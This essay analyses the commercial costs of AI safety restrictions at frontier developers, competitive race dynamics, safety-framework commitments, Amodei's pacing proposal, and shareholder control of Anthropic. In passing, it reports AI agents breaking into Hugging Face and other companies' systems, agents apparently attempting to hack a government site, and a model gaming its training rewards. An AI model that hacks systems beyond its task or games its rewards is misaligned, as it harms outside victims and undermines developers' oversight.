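| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | Safety, alignment and security research |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Sale of existing models |

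OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays included the two-week pause, and many other projects had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal".

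Some delays also improve the product. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for problems, including broken set-ups and ways for a model to cheat. Two months earlier, it had thrown away three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model learned to game its rewards. Training on broken tasks is likely to make a model worse at its job as well as less safe, so a developer might have made these repairs even without safety concerns.

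Amodei gives the largest estimate of what Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos. In October he wrote that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by the programming blog techtrenches.dev). That is a big loss if the lead was as long as he thinks. But he counts four months starting in February, and Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview for at least part of that month, so some of the four months would have passed before a release anyway. Amodei (2026) also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has given up revenue "at many points", but he doesn't say how much.

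### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

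*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a very different estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose the model is delayed from the start of March to mid-April. For six weeks, customers can't buy it and a rival may have the best model on the market. Meanwhile, Anthropic's researchers keep running smaller experiments and finding better training methods, which they can use in the postponed run. The April model is then more capable than the March version would have been, and perhaps almost as capable as anything Anthropic would otherwise have had by April. In that case, a product delay of weeks sets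 back Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities by only days. In a note to his essay, Amodei acknowledges that continued research will make up for some of the delay, but not all of it.

The delay could also have benefits beyond the two to three days. If six weeks of security work stops someone from stealing the weights, that is a large benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would.

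Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, gives a rough idea of the commercial cost. If the new model would have raised sales by 10% (an invented figure), making customers wait six weeks for it costs nearly $800 million in sales. The loss is smaller if customers buy later, and larger if they move to a competitor and stay there. There is some reason to expect a real loss, since the prospectus says that new models drive customers' use of Claude and therefore revenue.

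Outsiders cannot verify the length of the delay. As techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October. Techtrenches.dev is scathing about the announcement but still believes the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

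### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than a six-week delay, but Lifland expects it to matter more if the company keeps it up. In his group's model, keeping the wait throughout a takeoff (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

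The pretraining delay happens once, but the wait applies to every new frontier model. Each wait delays using a better model to build the next one, so the lost time adds up over several generations. It adds up slowly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives this reason for its estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Both this estimate and Lifland's use the AI Futures Project's model, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

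The two-week wait is probably a small burden for Anthropic, because the company can still sell a new model in the meantime, and safety, alignment and security research is exempt. The wait mainly affects capabilities researchers, who have to keep using the previous model.

A restriction that delayed dangerous capabilities much longer would probably cost a developer much more. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their illustrative breakdown, that research uses 64%, so the company would have to find other uses for about half of its computing power. It could sell some of that capacity to customers, which would offset part of the cost.

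US companies may also lose less ground to Chinese developers by delaying releases than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the US so closely. When American companies hold back their models, Chinese developers have less to learn from. The US industry as a whole therefore has less reason to worry about delays, but this doesn't help a company that delays while its American rivals carry on.

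### Lost usefulness

The cost of making a product less useful is the hardest to measure, and good evidence on wrongly blocked requests is scarce. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity filters on Claude Opus 5, released in July, to trigger 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The requests that only the older filters would have stopped may include many honest ones, but also some dangerous ones. Anthropic's rules for Opus 5 allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still restrict writing attacks, so the company evidently thought some cybersecurity work was safe enough to permit.

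There is a better bound on mistaken blocks inside the company. Soni reports that in August Anthropic screened more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Even if every block was a mistake, the screening would rarely have interfered with an agent's work. This bound doesn't apply to customers' requests, where filters have to screen strangers who may be trying to cause harm.

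Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison collected. During that period, the company began selling Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and it had stopped work on most new features in the spring. Revenue might have grown even faster without these limits, but they clearly didn't drive customers away in large numbers. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived, so price may have put off more customers than the safeguards did.

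Anthropic's current pause on general releases could be more expensive than the pretraining delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Postponing pretraining temporarily saves some money because the company hasn't yet run the expensive computation. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has already paid for that computation, and it forgoes sales to the general public for as long as it waits.

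OpenAI hasn't published any measure of how much offline training weakens agents. The loss is probably smallest in coding, which an agent can practise inside a sandbox, and largest in jobs such as booking travel on live websites. Coding agents bring in a large share of revenue, so a developer could probably accept agents that are somewhat worse at booking travel without losing much income.

### What it costs not to restrict

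A developer that skips a restriction may later have to deal with an incident the restriction would have prevented. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help review the incident, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. It also had to halt projects already under way and check each one. Anthropic had to review about 141,000 old test runs in its first search alone. Much of what the companies now count as the cost of safety is this kind of repair work, and some of it would have been cheaper to do in advance.

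But on computing power alone, preventing pauses doesn't clearly save money. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a month on inference that needs monitoring. At OpenAI's rate, the monitoring costs another $20 million a month. A two-week pause that leaves the same capacity idle wastes about $50 million, so the monitoring pays for itself only if it prevents at least one such pause every two and a half months. That rate is plausible, since OpenAI had two broad pauses within about three months. A developer can use some of the idle chips for other work, which makes a pause cheaper. But a pause also delays products and occupies staff, and those costs could easily be larger than the wasted computing power. Monitoring also prevents a pause only if the developer can stop a run in time, which OpenAI failed to do in September.

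Safety problems can also delay a finished product. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Stopping then is especially awkward because the company has already built the model and started to release it.

Lost trust is harder to see in a developer's accounts. OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter by late August, even though the company had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in in July. The launch of GPT-5.6 that month seems to have mattered far more to customers than the incident.

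People who monitor attacks may be less forgiving. The research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but that the tactics matched earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. A company whose agents have broken into other systems can expect to be suspected of later attacks, and will have to spend staff time checking whether its agents were responsible.

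The victims bear costs too. Hugging Face had to detect and investigate the break-in, and the small companies that Claude attacked had to worry about their data and credentials. Economists call these costs externalities because they fall on others, so the developer's own calculation leaves them out. In the calculation above, monitoring has to save the developer $20 million a month to be worth buying. If it saves the developer $15 million and everyone else $10 million, the total saving of $25 million justifies the cost, but a developer that considers only its own costs won't buy it.

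## Does competition lead developers to skip restrictions?

A developer deciding whether to adopt a restriction has to consider its rivals as well as its own costs. If the restriction delays a model by a month, some customers will sign up with a rival during that month. A simple game-theory model shows when this pressure is strong enough to make a developer skip a restriction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. Each can restrict its models or leave them unrestricted. If both make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one leaves its models unrestricted, its product is faster and more useful, so it gets 80 and the other gets 20. But each unrestricted developer adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost A and B 100 each.

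| | B restricts | B goes unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| A goes unrestricted | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B restricts, A gets 50 by restricting too, or 60 by going unrestricted (80 minus 20, for a 20% chance of losing 100). If B goes unrestricted, A gets 0 by restricting (20 minus 20), or 10 by going unrestricted (50 minus 40). So A does better by 10 without the restriction, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go unrestricted and end up with 10 each, when they could have had 50 each. Neither has to be greedy or careless for this to happen, and each might gladly adopt the restriction if it could be sure the other would.

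If the loss from a disaster rises to 200, A does better by restricting whatever B does, even though the developers compete just as hard as before. If B restricts, A gets 50 by restricting and 40 by going unrestricted. If B goes unrestricted, A loses 20 by restricting and 30 by going unrestricted. Going unrestricted always wins A another 30 of the market but takes away a fifth of what A would lose in a disaster, so restricting becomes the better choice once that loss passes 150.

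The result also flips if the restriction loses a developer fewer customers. Suppose a lone unrestricted developer takes only 60 and leaves its rival 40, because the restriction barely slows the product. By going unrestricted, A then gains 10 but loses 20, so it will restrict even when its loss from a disaster is only 100. Competition should therefore lead developers to skip restrictions that lose them many customers and protect them from little. It should have much less effect on restrictions that lose few customers or that protect a developer from ruin.

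Because losses to outsiders are externalities, neither developer's best choice would change even if the disaster also cost the public 10,000.

Real developers also make this choice repeatedly. A developer that drops its restrictions gains 10 in the first round, but if its rival then drops its own permanently, both get 10 instead of 50 in every later round. That threat can keep both developers restricted, as long as each can see what the other is doing and neither expects one big win to end the contest. Debt pushes developers toward dropping restrictions. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a personal blog post, expresses concern that the two leading companies are driven by the need to repay debt as well as by competition. A company that can't survive on 20 has even more reason to drop its restrictions than the table shows.

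### Models of the race

The best-known early model of this kind is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, and the chance of disaster depends on how much of it the winner skipped. The danger can grow with the number of teams and with the hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind knows that being careful could lose it the race.

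*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a more detailed race numerically. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They spend a fixed 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about how to control each level of capability when it gets there. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time.

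Gan then works out how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. If all three follow a common rule, the answer is simply *r*, the rate at which they discount later income, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For a racing developer, it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. The first term is three times as large as under the common rule because each developer counts only its own loss in a catastrophe, not the losses of the other two. The second term is what a developer gives up to its rivals by arriving later. With *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%. A racing developer would therefore accept a month's delay only if it removed about 33 times as much danger as the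 three developers would require if they acted together.

| What the developers do | Computing power spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 5% | 75.0% |
| All three race | 25% | 53.6% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace, two race | 5% | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 5% | 5.8% |
| All three follow a common rule | 25% | 4.1% |

These figures come from a model with illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. Starting from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a much smaller gap. The racing risk also depends heavily on the strength of the contest, and would fall from 75% to 49% if a month's lead helped only half as much.

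The comparisons between rows are more useful than any single number. In the model, making all three developers spend five times as much on safety removes less than a third of the risk, partly because safer AI systems make speed less dangerous, so each developer races faster. They raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic need sales to pay for their chips, but Gan's model leaves out sales made during the race. The rebound it predicts is therefore probably too large. A smaller rebound still seems likely, because a developer that trusts its monitoring more will probably give its agents more to do.

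Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms keep racing if the shared risk is low and stop if it is high. The simple game changed in the same way when the loss rose from 100 to 200. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slower pace is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. Developers who are trying to go slowly together need to know that nobody is cheating. Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model because the teams there have no slower pace to protect, and they use what they learn about a rival only to judge how much safety they can keep without losing.

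### When customers pay for safety

In a racing model, the harm affects every developer at once. Much of the harm from ordinary AI products instead falls on the customer, who can refuse to pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, rather than the supplier, face the fines or damaged reputation that result from such mistakes.

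The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the supplier over a fee, decides whether to do more training of its own, and competes for travellers. A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the supplier can charge more for it. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even though it never pays for an accident.

Competition between the agencies encourages safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Tsoy finds that this generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may still invest too little. Suppose better training would cost the supplier $600,000 and save each of ten agencies $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. If the supplier can capture only half of the savings through higher fees, it loses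 $100,000 by providing the training, so it won't. The agencies would be willing to cover that loss between them, but each bargains separately and nobody arranges it.

The supplier's incentive to train for safety grows with the number of customers, because one round of training makes the product safer for all of them. With enough customers, the supplier can do so much training that the customers stop doing any themselves. It also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges for each unit of text.

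Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The main version of Tsoy's economic model has only one supplier, so it can't show how OpenAI and Anthropic would respond to each other. It also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful. That may be true of training a chatbot not to invent cancellation rules, but cutting an agent off from the network does make it less useful.

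Developers advertise safety when their customers stand to benefit. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* listed resistance to prompt injection among the new model's improvements, along with a lower chance of taking actions that are hard to reverse. Customers would lose files or data if the model failed in these ways. A stranger whose server an agent attacks during a test isn't a customer, so they can't press the developer for more safety by negotiating a lower fee.

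Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic tells investors it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. Anthropic also tells investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. Both statements can be true if the market pays for some kinds of safety and not others.

Employees can also put pressure on developers. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Pressure from recruits could support restrictions that customers wouldn't pay for, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about risks to outsiders.

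Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doesn't think it justifies the strategy. He thinks Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think it is what Anthropic wants to hear. In terms of the simple game, a Race to the Top reduces what a developer loses by restricting, but if the race also makes models dangerous sooner, both developers could still end up worse off.

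### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks, the policies in which developers promise safeguards for more capable models, give some direct evidence of competitive pressure, because three of the largest developers refer to their rivals in them.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

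The same *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much firmer rule for models at the Critical level. OpenAI acted on that rule in August 2026 by restricting Astra, although its rivals were still releasing models.

Google DeepMind set a broader condition than OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it warned that it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

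Anthropic changed its promises the most. In its first framework, published in September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). A footnote in the October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

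Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, it says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

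OpenAI's clause says it may weaken its promise if a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic's appendix starts with a weaker promise and strengthens it if rivals behave well. In the simple game, Anthropic's approach lets both developers avoid the worse outcome. If A and B can each bind themselves to restrict whenever the other does, they are choosing between 50 each and 10 each, and both will choose 50. But at least two developers must make the promise, and each must be able to check on the other. Because Anthropic's appendix depends on confidence in rivals' behaviour, it has little effect while those rivals keep most of their work secret.

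Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused alone. It says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and careful developers could no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and concedes that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

The models only partly support this argument. In the simple game, a developer that restricts alone cuts the chance of disaster from 40% to 20%, but its own payoff falls from 10 to 0. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction a common rule achieves. One developer's restraint doesn't increase the danger in either model. It could do so only if the careful developer provided a safety benefit that would be lost if it fell behind, such as research that others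 copy or influence over future laws. Both models omit such benefits, which could be real. But a company that preferred not to stop would also want to believe in them, so the argument needs better evidence than Anthropic has offered.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected to the idea that promises to delay had always depended on what rivals did. The commenter argued that it would be odd for a company that says it will delay if necessary to mean "unless other groups are not also delaying". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that newspaper reports blaming competitive pressure left a lot out but weren't wrong.

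### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

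In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't plan or deceive well enough to be worth studying for those problems. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models had become good research material, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

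Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get access to each company similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access. The other two steps, which would slow progress, depend on other companies and governments. His stated reason was that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

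Amodei had therefore accepted most of the argument from the simple game. He wanted the 50 that both developers get when both restrict, but wasn't willing to accept the 0 that A gets by restricting alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticised him for this. It compares the essay with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in protest at the risks the industry was taking, and finds that Amodei made the same diagnosis but didn't commit to slowing down alone. Infobae called letting evaluators in a serious measure, but said it lets other people check what Anthropic does without slowing the company down.

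Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that binds everyone tends to suit whoever is ahead, since it leaves the order unchanged. That is a reason to be suspicious of the details of Amodei's plan, but his account of the incentives could still be right. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubted that the measures matched the danger. He quoted an earlier Anthropic statement that if one company paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is".

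Rival companies were friendlier. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This was a notable change of tone from June, when OpenAI published a report arguing that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", a day before Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI wanted democratic governments to decide.

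Musk replied "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect outsiders from misuse of a new model, but it wouldn't help with accidents inside a company like the one at Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI never planned to release.

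Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, Freedom Bunker reported.

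Altman's promise on evaluators is the best sign in these replies that one developer's example can influence another. But evaluators cost little and don't make a product slower or less useful, so they resemble the case in the simple game where the unrestricted developer takes only 60 and competition isn't much of an obstacle. A developer gives up even less by agreeing in public that everyone should slow down.

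### Releases after calls to slow down

Anthropic released a new product shortly after each of its two big calls for a slower pace. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, five days after its June statement, and Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. OpenAI responded to Opus 5.5 the same day with two cheaper GPT-6 models (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which runs 30% faster than the model it replaced (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Sonnet 5.5*).

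The timing is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because a company prepares a release long before the launch, and an essay published ten days earlier could hardly have changed it. Amodei had also written that pacing wouldn't mean halting training or technical progress, and Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". By Anthropic's account, Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. The release therefore did more to make existing abilities cheaper than to extend them, although Anthropic also called it "the new leading model".

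Opus 5.5 also came with restrictions that made it less useful. It hands most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic planned to give verified security professionals broader access. It released the model with these restrictions even though the model faced direct competition from OpenAI on its first day.

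The following two months are better evidence, since the companies had time to change their plans, and their releases showed no obvious slowdown. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far, with Mythos available only to vetted organisations. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had supported the call for pacing.

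Anthropic gave investors a commercial reason for frequent, overlapping releases. Its prospectus, Wang and Soni reported, treats them as necessary to stay at the frontier. If that is right, a developer that skips one release loses more than a few weeks of sales, because customers judge it by whether it keeps up. The gap between 50 and 20 in the simple game would then be about right for a long delay.

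### Restricting alone

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted or delayed some of their work, and none of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. OpenAI twice stopped large parts of its training and then moved frontier training offline. Anthropic paused risky training tasks in the summer and delayed its next pretraining run in November. These decisions contradict, at least in its simple form, some analysts' claim to Reuters that no leading developer would slow down if that risked giving its rivals an advantage.

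In August, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means setting up processes that prevent a race to the bottom. A company can do the first by itself, and will often have selfish reasons to, such as protecting its own experiments and its models' weights. In these cases the developer's own loss may well be closer to 200 than to 100. Such reasons would explain OpenAI's pauses and the extra security work before Anthropic's pretraining run.

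Mythos Preview fits it less well. The people most at risk from its strong hacking skills were the owners of vulnerable software, and Anthropic gave up sales to protect them. Anthropic may have feared blame and lawsuits if criminals used the model, or simply thought that releasing it would be wrong. It was also ahead, and a developer with a lead can be careful for a while without falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, likewise, a team with a large lead in skill needs to take fewer risks. The restriction on that class of model ended after about two months, which is consistent with caution lasting only as long as the lead. It is also consistent with better safeguards having become ready by then, and Anthropic did add new ones to Fable 5.

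Customer demand can't explain most of these cases. Customers had no stake in whether OpenAI trained its models on live websites or stored copies, and the training restrictions didn't improve the products they were already using. Tsoy's mechanism better explains limits that customers can see and benefit from, such as protection against prompt injection.

The steps developers have taken alone are temporary, limited, or useful to the developers themselves. By contrast, the promise that Anthropic withdrew because of competition would have required it to stop training until its safeguards were adequate, however long that took, with no assurance that anyone else would stop. The simple game predicts that a developer will drop this sort of restriction, because it could lose most of the market while its rivals continued to create much of the risk.

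## What power do shareholders have, and how have they used it?

When a board keeps a costly restriction, its shareholders make less money. Shareholders who object can sue the directors, vote them out, or sell their shares and push the price down. Lawsuits and votes are hard to use against most frontier developers, because courts give directors wide discretion and founders or a nonprofit foundation usually control the votes.

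### What directors owe shareholders

Delaware law governs many of the largest US companies. It requires directors to inform themselves before making decisions (the duty of care) and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). A shareholder who thinks directors have breached either duty can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

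Such a suit is unlikely to succeed if it challenges a decision to spend money on safety. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that informed directors with no personal stake acted properly, and it won't overrule them just because the decision lost money. Suppose a board delays a model by six weeks and the company loses $800 million in sales. The board would need only a plausible reason why the delay could be good for the company, such as preventing theft of the model's weights or preventing an accident that would drive customers away.

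Directors face more legal risk if they say that shareholders' money doesn't matter. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The founders wanted to protect the site's public-spirited culture and openly said they were not trying to increase the company's value. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't adopt a policy of not trying to increase its value. So a restriction that protects only people with no connection to the company is legally safest when the board can also name a benefit to the company, which is seldom difficult.

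Directors also don't have to account for externalities. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that most of the company's investors own shares across the whole market, so they lose when Meta harms the rest of the economy. The court dismissed the case because Meta's directors owe duties to investors only as shareholders of Meta. A pension fund that holds shares in both a developer and companies the developer's AI agents might break into can prefer stricter limits, but it can't make the developer's board share that preference.

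Directors have a duty to watch for serious risks. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder suit go ahead in 2019 because the board seemed to have had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board could face a similar suit if it never asked for reports on containment. But shareholders must show bad faith, so a board that asks for regular reports and then makes poor decisions is fairly safe from liability.

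### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. xAI began as one in Nevada but gave up the status in 2024, before it became part of SpaceX.

Delaware's version requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors can therefore openly accept a financial cost to benefit people outside the company, which Craigslist's directors could not do.

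They don't have to accept it, though. The law sets no weights for the three interests, and a court will uphold almost any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could reasonably choose. A board that dropped a restriction to keep up with rivals could argue that staying at the frontier serves the mission. Anthropic has made a similar argument against pausing unilaterally.

Only shareholders can sue on the grounds that directors gave too little weight to the public, and they must own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. An outsider such as Hugging Face could sue a developer over damage to its servers, but not over how the directors had weighed the public's interests.

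Anthropic's listing in November 2026 greatly lowered this barrier. Its last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. At the closing price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares. A foundation or a rich critic can now afford to sue on behalf of the mission, and so can a shareholder who thinks Anthropic is too cautious. Either would still have to persuade a court to overrule the directors.

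Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic still sold its shares at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78, though there is no way to know whether they would have sold for more without that status.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only one of them.

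| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes |
| F | A company called Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of ordinary votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | No votes except where the law requires them |
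| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to use the Class F share, because each has one vote on it. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute the Class F share's 50.1% of the votes. Each founder also owns ordinary shares that carry about 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the founders have about 61%. If they voted together, they could keep a director who supported a training pause even if every other Class A shareholder voted to remove that director for it.

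Outside shareholders have even less say over most of the board, because the trust chooses the majority. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the trustees as financially disinterested, meaning they lose no money if the share price falls. The founders' voting share applies in elections for the other directors.

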